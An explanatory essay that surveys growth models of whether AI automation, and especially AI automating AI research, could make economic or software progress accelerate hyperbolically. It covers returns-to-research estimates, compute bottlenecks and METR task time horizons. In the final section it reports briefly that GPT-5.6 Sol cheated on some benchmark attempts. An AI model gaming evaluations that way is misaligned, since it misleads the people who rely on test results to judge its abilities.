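The blogger Scott Alexander offers an explanation for why acceleration stopped. He plots the doubling time of world output through history. It falls until about 1960, on a path that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, and then stops falling. His graph counts years backwards from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the last few decades, but the same change appears when Christiano plots doubling times against the size of the economy instead.

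Alexander traces the change to population. For most of history, more output meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people meant more ideas, which raised output again. In the twentieth century, richer families chose to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Machines did much of the work that additional people would have done, but they couldn't come up with new ideas.

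This explanation agrees with Kremer's theory, and the timing fits well, since world population growth peaked in the 1960s. It works less well for the richest countries, where income per person had been growing at a fairly steady rate since the nineteenth century. Part of the acceleration in world output before 1960 must therefore have come from industry spreading to more countries, which would have raised the world's growth rate even if growth in the richest countries had not accelerated.

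If Alexander is right, the feedback loop stopped because extra output no longer led to more researchers, not because hyperbolic growth had reached a physical limit. Growth could accelerate again if there were a new way to turn output into researchers, and he suggests AI might provide one.

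## Why automating work could make economic growth accelerate

Many economists who think growth could accelerate again expect AI to restore the old feedback between output and ideas, because an economy that can build its own workers and researchers no longer depends on birth rates. Their argument starts from the equation that explains why modern growth has been so steady.

### Steady growth from a growing research effort

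In 1995 Charles Jones gave the idea production function the form that most of this work uses:

growth rate of A = aS^λ/A^β

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and a is a constant. The parameter λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces.

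Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn, and the bottom grows at β times the growth rate of technology. If technology improves too fast, the bottom outpaces the top and the growth rate falls. If it improves too slowly, the growth rate rises. It settles where the two keep pace:

growth rate of A = λn/β = rn

where r is the returns ratio. With r at 0.3 and effort growing by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.2% a year. This growth is exponential only because research effort is growing exponentially too. If effort levelled off, technology would keep improving, but at a falling rate.

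In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured US research effort as research spending divided by the pay of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth nearly halved. Growth per unit of effort therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. They found similar declines in most of the crops, diseases and companies they studied.

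A single technology, such as computer chips or perhaps AI software, can have a far higher returns ratio, r, than the economy around it. Doubling chip density at the usual pace now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by only about 7% a year. That makes β 7/35, or 0.2, for chips, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues in effect set λ to 1, so r equals 1/β, which is 5 for chips and only about 0.3 for the economy.

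Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that this method compares each year's growth with the same year's researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that has benefits over many years and gradually wears out. The delay alone may not matter much, because if research effort grows steadily, a fixed delay changes the measured level of research productivity but not how fast it falls. The loss of knowledge is a bigger problem, because research that only replaces lost knowledge doesn't show up as growth. The estimate of β is therefore less certain than the direction of the trend.

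### What changes when output can buy workers

A richer economy can't simply buy a larger population, but it can build more machines. Suppose that output is

Y = A × M^α

where M is the stock of machines, including computers that run AI workers. If machines can do every job, twice as many of them produce twice as much, and α is 1. If production still needs a fixed number of people, α is lower.

Now suppose the economy spends fixed shares of its output on new machines and research. In the long run, 1% more output buys 1% more machines, which raise output by α percent. It also buys 1% more research, which raises technology, and therefore output, by r percent. If α + r is less than 1, each round of this loop adds less than the one before, and growth fades. If the sum is more than 1, each round adds more, and growth is hyperbolic.

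Erdil and Besiroglu derive this condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They take r to be 0.32, from the 2020 published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, so growth is hyperbolic for any α above 0.68. Ideas can get much harder to find without preventing hyperbolic growth.

The exponent b follows from α + r in a simple case. Let X be all past spending on machines and research, with λ at 1 and nothing wearing out. Output is then proportional to X^(α + r), and X grows each year by a fixed share of output. The growth rate of X is proportional to Y/X, which is proportional to Y^(1 − 1/(α + r)). Output's growth rate is a fixed multiple of this, so output follows the growth equation with

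b = 1 − 1/(α + r)

The table compares two economies. In both, output starts out growing at 3% a year, r is 0.32, and machines do all the research. In the first, production still depends heavily on people.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| α + r | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| b | −0.22 | 0.24 |
| Growth rate after 50 years | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| Growth rate after 100 years | 1.8% | 11% |
| Growth rate after 125 years | 1.6% | 33% |
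| Blow-up | never | after about 138 years |

Even the hyperbolic economy takes more than a century to reach very fast growth, because its growth rate starts at 3%. If automation first raised that rate to 15%, the blow-up would be less than 28 years away. A forecast of rapid takeoff therefore needs reasons for growth both to jump and to keep rising.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson connects this loop to the ancient record. Like Alexander, Davidson thinks growth stopped accelerating because richer families had fewer children, but dates the change to around 1880. AI systems that replaced people in production and research would restore the feedback.

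Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Davidson finds this plausible but far from certain by 2100, and Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively puts the probability at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. Davidson also considers stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth would leave fewer new researchers to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

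Experts in the most comprehensive survey Davidson found expected much slower growth. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey did not mention advanced AI, and it showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century.

### A fast exponential can also be explosive

Davidson's definition depends on the growth rate rather than the shape of the curve, so an economy that kept doubling every 2.6 years would come close to meeting it indefinitely.

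Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument leads to exponential growth. Technology stays fixed, but the economy can build AI workers as well as other machines. Doubling both doubles output, so every doubling takes the same time. That time depends mainly on the cost of an AI worker.

The cost estimate assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain, which is taken to perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 2023 hardware prices, an AI worker would then cost about $15,000. If the economy invested at least a fifth of its output, growth would exceed 30% a year. This result holds even if building the machines is delayed by a few years, but it depends heavily on the assumption about software.

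Their third argument is that if AI took over many tasks within a few years, output could surge to a higher level, even if growth then slowed again. After weighing the three arguments and nine objections, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", and warn against confidence in that number.

In a review of economic models of AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not. The condition α + r > 1 suggests why, because with r at 0.32, the sum stays below 1 unless machines do most of the work in production, even if they do all the research.

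### How much machines must take over

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, output grows faster than exponentially but always stays finite, while in Type II it becomes infinite in a finite time. If machines do all production while technology improves at a constant rate, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, which is Type I. If machines also do all the research, growth can be Type II.

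Whether partial automation can cause a blow-up depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. When it is exactly 1, a blow-up is possible without full automation. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, a blow-up occurs with machines doing half the tasks in production and half in research, but the example assumes an r of 2. With an r of 0.32, production contributes 0.5 and research only 0.16, for a total of 0.66, far short of the 1 needed for a blow-up.

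When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest one limits output, so partial automation can't produce an explosion. It can still make exponential growth faster. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a faster-growing research workforce.

Aghion and colleagues relate this to Baumol's cost disease. When a sector improves quickly, its products become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, while slow sectors come to dominate the economy. Computers became about 10^11 times faster after the Second World War, but power stations, whose efficiency is limited by physical laws, improved only modestly, and economic growth did not speed up. Even a superintelligence might leave output finite if it couldn't greatly improve some essential physical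 task.

### Looking for signs of acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked in US data for early signs of a singularity, by which he means growth above 20% a year. In his model, computers and software improve rapidly and easily replace labour, so they account for a growing share of production. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. The growth rate rises exponentially, so this is a Type I explosion, in which output never becomes infinite at a finite date.

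He ran six tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but the critical level is over a century away |
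| Poor measurement is hiding faster productivity growth | No |

Four tests are negative or ambiguous, and the two positive ones suggest that a singularity is about a century away or more. The tests are good evidence that computers had not made growth accelerate by about 2015, when the data end. The projected dates are much less reliable, because they assume that past trends in capital continue at the same pace, which would change if the arguments about AI are right. Capital's share may also be a poor warning sign, since in one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations growth accelerates for 150 years while that share stays constant.

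### Do the results rest on a knife edge?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes both Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu for relying on models that are extremely sensitive to one number, α. If technology is fixed and α is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If α is slightly lower, growth fades, and if it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity.

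This describes the models correctly, but it is exponential growth that requires an exact value, a sum of exactly 1. Hyperbolic growth needs only a sum above 1, and Erdil and Besiroglu's figures give 1.32. Sums just above and just below 1 also produce similar growth for a very long time. If output starts out growing at 3% a year, after a century it grows at 3.2% with a sum of 1.02 and 2.8% with a sum of 0.98. With a sum of 1.02, output becomes infinite only after 1,700 years.

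The think tank's doubts about r are more serious. When α is 1, the whole margin above the threshold comes from r, and the think tank expects r to fall towards zero as research expands, unless a major technological breakthrough occurs. If it did, even a small dependence on a fixed input such as land could make growth fade. Bloom and colleagues estimated r from decades in which research effort rose 23-fold, so their estimate is weak evidence about an economy with a million times as many researchers.

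The critique also argues that increasing returns in one sector may not add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in better ways of making pizza, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't help much with making those. This is less of a problem for the estimate of r, which already covers the whole economy and includes the cost of moving to new products.

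The remaining objection is that people can consume only so much. This limit wouldn't stop growth at once, because investment counts as output too, but it's unclear what all the new machines would be for. According to the critique, AI is likely to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but it is hard to imagine growth staying at 30% a year for long.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case for slow acceleration. It calls essential tasks "weak links", because the worst-performing one limits the whole, and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. If AI did half of all human work infinitely well, and that work was worth about a third of US output, total output would rise by less than a fifth. Output would rise by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, more than triple with 0.75, and become infinite with 1.

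Over time, machines take over more tasks, which speeds up research, which improves the machines. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of this loop in a number, Φ (phi), that plays the same role as α + r. If Φ is below 1 and population grows at rate n, the economy settles into exponential growth at a rate of

Φn/(1 − Φ)

If Φ is above 1, income becomes infinite at a finite date. The paper works out one case with Φ above 1 and one with Φ below 1, both with population growing by 1% a year.

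In the first case, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, in which machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Φ is 0.95, so long-run growth is 0.95 × 1%/0.05, or 19% a year. But growth approaches that rate so slowly that it is still only 2.5% in 2075. In the second case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Φ is 2.06, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

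To get these figures, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. A Φ of 0.90 would give a long-run rate of 9% instead of 19%.

The history of computing gives some support to the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that people still have to decide which calculations to run. This is good evidence that improving one input isn't enough, but weaker evidence about AI that can also choose the calculations. Jones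 accepts that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The forecasts differ mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the wider dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. In an earlier post, Coey (2025) pointed out that cost disease can hold back total growth while AI transforms large sectors and greatly raises living standards.

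*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a far earlier date than Jones and Tonetti. In its model, progress in one research sector makes researchers in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if these two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this if machines take over tasks fast enough, an assumption Jones and Tonetti reject in their slower case.

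The models predict several different curves.

| Model | What machines take over | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, fixed technology | All production | Faster exponential |
| Aghion and colleagues, gradual automation | A constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year | Faster exponential |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Almost all tasks, very slowly | Exponential at 19% a year in the long run |
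| Aghion and colleagues, steady technical progress | All production | Double exponential, no blow-up |
| Nordhaus | A rising share of production | Growth rate rises exponentially, no blow-up |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, improving technology | Production and research | Hyperbola if α + r is above 1 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | Almost all tasks, quickly | Blow-up before 2060 |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research, 5% in other sectors | Blow-up within six years |

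Growth figures may not show for a long time which curve an economy is on. Jones and Tonetti also ran their historical-pace case with two other assumptions about the last few tasks. Growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task, but if people must always do 3% of them, it falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. The paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

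## Whether AI that improves AI would grow hyperbolically

A takeoff in AI software needs much less automation than explosive growth in the whole economy, which needs machines that can do nearly every kind of work. If AI systems can do AI research, better software immediately adds to the research workforce, without new factories or chips. The idea production function gives steady growth when the number of human researchers grows steadily, but with this feedback it gives hyperbolic growth if the returns ratio r is above 1.

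### When the researchers are software

Let A now be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power that runs AI researchers. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips, so research effort is C × A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = aC^λ × A^(λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation with b = λ − β, which is positive when r is above 1.

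The ratio r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. AI researchers multiply along with the software, so if r is above 1, each doubling of total effort more than doubles the workforce. If r is below 1, progress slows.

Developers can also use better training methods to build more capable models instead of running more copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* assumes that research output then rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption it calls "potentially questionable". Ord calls the case with more copies a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter.

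The case for a takeoff through this loop has four premises:

1. AI systems can take over all of AI research, or enough of it.
2. Once they have, r is above 1.
3. A fixed supply of computing power doesn't hold back the research.
4. r stays above 1 long enough for progress to become very fast.

### How much AI research AI can do

AI systems already write most of the code at leading AI companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, according to company figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time for every human workday. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* cites that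 figure but warns that it measures activity, not effective research labour.

AI systems have a mixed record on harder research tasks. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they have found better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did, and an automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. High benchmark scores also don't always lead to more productive work.

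In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish and had trouble recovering from dead ends.

The first premise was therefore not yet true in late 2026. AI did most of the coding, but humans still made most of the judgements about research. These failures are weak evidence about how long humans will keep that role, because AI systems are rapidly getting better at AI research. Even a few remaining human tasks matter. Thorstad argues that a single component that resists improvement can hold back a whole process.

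### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of research effort with the improvement in software over the same period. In computer vision, the research group Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025) drew heavily on Epoch AI's estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and argued that progress could plausibly accelerate after full automation.

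Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also start from 1.4, then correct it for ways a software takeoff would differ from the past.

| Correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining also count | 4 |
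| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The first correction alone can determine whether growth is hyperbolic. It counts a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings in the number of AI researchers, a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. If the remaining corrections stay in proportion, using 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

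Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields include values below 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

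Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. Language models, for instance, use "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Computing power doubled about 1.9 times a year, staff 1.2 times and software efficiency 1.6 times. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, so combined research effort doubled about 1.66 times a year, and r is 1.6/1.66, or about 0.96. This measure leaves out research done elsewhere. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

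Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find, and points to the rising number of researchers that Moore's law requires. The models already include this effect, as β. It prevents acceleration only if it outweighs the growth of the workforce, and the estimate of r from the same chip data was about 5. That estimate counts research spending on equipment as well as on people, so r for labour alone would be lower. Falling research productivity is therefore a good reason to expect a lower r, but not to expect an r below 1.

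### Similar ratios, very different curves

For its main calculation, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages Ho and Whitfill's figures for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.39. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take

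4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In most models, extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, which keeps λ at or below 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.72 and b only 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up would take 12 doublings and about 23 months.

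Davidson and Houlden's estimates imply a far weaker acceleration. Their median value of λ is 0.6, and they attribute half of software progress to researchers and half to experiments, which halves the effect of extra labour. With β at 0.25, b is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.05.

| | r | b | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | 1.39 | 0.39 | 76% as long | 8.5 |
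| The same r with λ = 1 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 82% as long | 12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, median values | 1.2 | 0.05 | 97% as long | 66 |

The two papers measure software in different units, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as one doubling if it is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers, so one doubling of training efficiency is about two of their doublings. Each doubling of training efficiency would then take 93% as long as the last, which is still much closer to exponential growth than 76% is. The equation has a blow-up date if and only if r is above 1. Forecasting how fast growth accelerates also requires λ, and Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence about its value.

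### Experiments need computing power

Better software can increase the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips available for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill show that if progress depends two-thirds on computing power and one-third on labour, and only labour grows, r falls to a third of its value. Their central estimates of r then drop from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between about 0.4 and 0.6, all of which imply that progress slows down.

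Davidson and Houlden reduce r for the same reason, but only by a quarter, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of computing power, so developers haven't been able to run many more such experiments in recent years, yet software still improved. This is a reasonable argument for a smaller reduction, but it doesn't establish how large the reduction should be, and the sign of b may depend on that.

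Both calculations assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, which means labour can always make up for missing computing power to some extent. If the elasticity is below 1, even unlimited labour can speed up research only by a fixed factor. With equal weights on labour and computing power, that factor depends on the elasticity as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speed-up |
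|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no limit |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the case in the third row, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. This limit rules out a singularity with fixed computing power, but a year's progress at today's pace would take about 12 days.

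Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour can readily replace computing power, but in a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest AI models, labour is a poor replacement. More efficient software doesn't remove this bottleneck by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for large training runs in the same proportion.

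The main question is whether researchers can learn what works at large scale from small experiments. They already do so in some cases, such as predicting how a model's performance will improve with size. But some improvements bring large gains only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. This would provide better evidence than company records, in which staff and computing power grew together, making their effects hard to separate.

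Data could become another bottleneck. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI research is well placed to get around this, since a system can change its code and quickly test whether that helped, but progress in fields like biology may have to wait for slow and expensive tests.

### More copies or better researchers

A model that represents research labour as a single quantity implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

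Tadepalli divides research into many essential tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If efficiency rises without limit while capability stays the same, total research output can rise only so far. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, the limit is about 6-fold if AI can do half the tasks, 370-fold if it can do 90% and 130,000-fold if it can do 99%. If capability rises alone, the same computing power merely has to cover more tasks.

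Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns ratio, and the outcome depends on the lower of the two. If both are above 1, the model reaches infinity at a finite date, even though people always keep some share of the tasks. A takeoff in this model can happen without full automation, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates a ratio of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate relies on the task time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organization METR of how long a task AI can complete. The ratio for efficiency is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both ratios are above 1 in 49% of simulations. Whether an explosion occurs depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in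 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so it doesn't include the bottlenecks that worry Ho and Whitfill.

Thorstad raises a different problem with treating software progress as growth in intelligence. In areas such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvements in performance. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether continued exponential growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and software gains, would make AI capabilities grow linearly, exponentially or at a rate in between.

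This objection is weaker against the blow-up than it might seem. If every doubling of software quality adds one fixed step of capability, capability still goes to infinity on the same date, because the doublings come faster and faster. The objection matters much more if software quality has a ceiling. Forty doublings, for example, would multiply efficiency a trillion times but add only forty steps of capability.

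### How long r can stay above 1

Software can't improve forever, so r must eventually fall below 1. To estimate how far away the limit is, Davidson and Houlden compare AI with the human brain. A person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years of learning. They suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28 operations, so matching human learning would make training 10,000 times more efficient. They expect that better data and algorithms could make training much more efficient than human learning, and estimate the total possible gain at 10^6 to 10^16 times. At the recent pace of about a tenfold gain a year from software and hardware together, that amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress. They acknowledge that this part of the model involves a fair amount of guesswork.

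In their simulation, r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. With the median values, r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 years of progress away. The simulation counts a year of progress as four doublings, so the ceiling is 44 doublings away and r drops below 1 after seven or eight. By then, progress is only about a sixth faster than at the start.

Most of the speed-up in the median case comes from a jump when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. In a simple calculation with their median values, the extra copies multiply the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the extra speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, which makes progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers gave speed-ups from 10 to 28 times. To be cautious,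 Davidson and Houlden use a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32.

They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Thirty years of progress in one year would probably take a radically new approach to AI. Three years of progress in one year needs little or no hyperbolic growth, since a large initial jump can produce it even if progress then slows down. For ten years of progress in one year, r usually has to stay above 1 for a long time, and the ceiling has to be far away.

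Thorstad mainly objects that the singularity hypothesis needs fast growth to last until machines are far more intelligent than people, and that its supporters have not given strong enough evidence that it will. This is a fair objection to the fourth premise, because estimates of r come from a period when people did the research and computing power grew quickly, and there are no data on how r changes when software is a million times more efficient.

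Retraining could also slow the loop, because training a new model can take three months or more. If that time were fixed, software would never become infinite in finite time, as with any fixed generation time. Davidson and Houlden assume that developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training whenever progress speeds up. If software would otherwise have to double five times before progress became twice as fast, with retraining it has to double six times. This hardly changes their probabilities, but it assumes that training can keep getting shorter. Developers could also keep improving the same model after pretraining, although nobody knows how much it would improve.

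### Adding chips and the wider economy

All these estimates hold hardware fixed, but AI could also design better chips, and a richer economy could buy more of them. Davidson and colleagues include such effects in their model of linked research sectors, which reached a singularity within six years.

In a simplified example, suppose that r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, so neither could sustain acceleration by itself. Better chips and better software each allow more AI researchers to run. When total research effort doubles, software doubles 0.7 times and chip performance 0.5 times, so the AI workforce doubles 1.2 times. Because the workforce doubles more than once for each doubling of effort, the two loops together produce hyperbolic growth. If higher output also pays for more chips and research, the feedback is stronger.

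An r below 1 for software, as in Ho and Whitfill's adjusted estimates, therefore doesn't rule out a wider takeoff, but it makes a sudden one less likely. AI companies can use better software almost immediately, while a new generation of chips takes years to design and manufacture.

### Where the modellers expect the equation to fail

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* treats infinite progress in finite time as a sign that the model has broken down, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ho and Whitfill similarly point out that the equation gives infinite progress in five minutes if there are infinitely many researchers, even though researchers as good as Alec Radford would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Economists developed the equation for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a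 year, not many times over.

Ord adds that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower level. In the calculation with r = 1.39, software becomes about 500 times better in the first 17 months, which is about nine doublings, and the infinitely many doublings after that take less than two more months. The model could therefore be right about the first nine doublings even if it is wrong about all the later ones.

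## What the measured trends in AI capability show

Measuring what AI systems can do is a more direct way to look for acceleration than estimating the returns ratio. The best-known measure, METR's task time horizon, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. It is much harder to tell whether the growth rate is still rising, partly because METR has had trouble finding tasks long enough for the newest models.

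### Measuring AI in human working time

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors do most of the tasks first, and METR averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a curve to the results:

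p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and s is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% task time horizon. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^s must equal 1/4.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that s is about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher reliability, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% figures, because measuring them would take many more short tasks.

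The task time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate doesn't mean an agent has a 50% chance on every task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times and the end of the scale

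In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. This lowered the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the estimate of yearly growth from a factor of 10 to a factor of 17. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) uses a doubling time of four months, or growth by a factor of 8 a year.

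| Model | Date | 50% task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |

The first two figures come from the older tasks. The three values for GPT-5.6 Sol differ in how they score attempts in which the model cheated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, those attempts count as failures in the lowest value, are left out of the middle one, and count as successes in the highest. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust.

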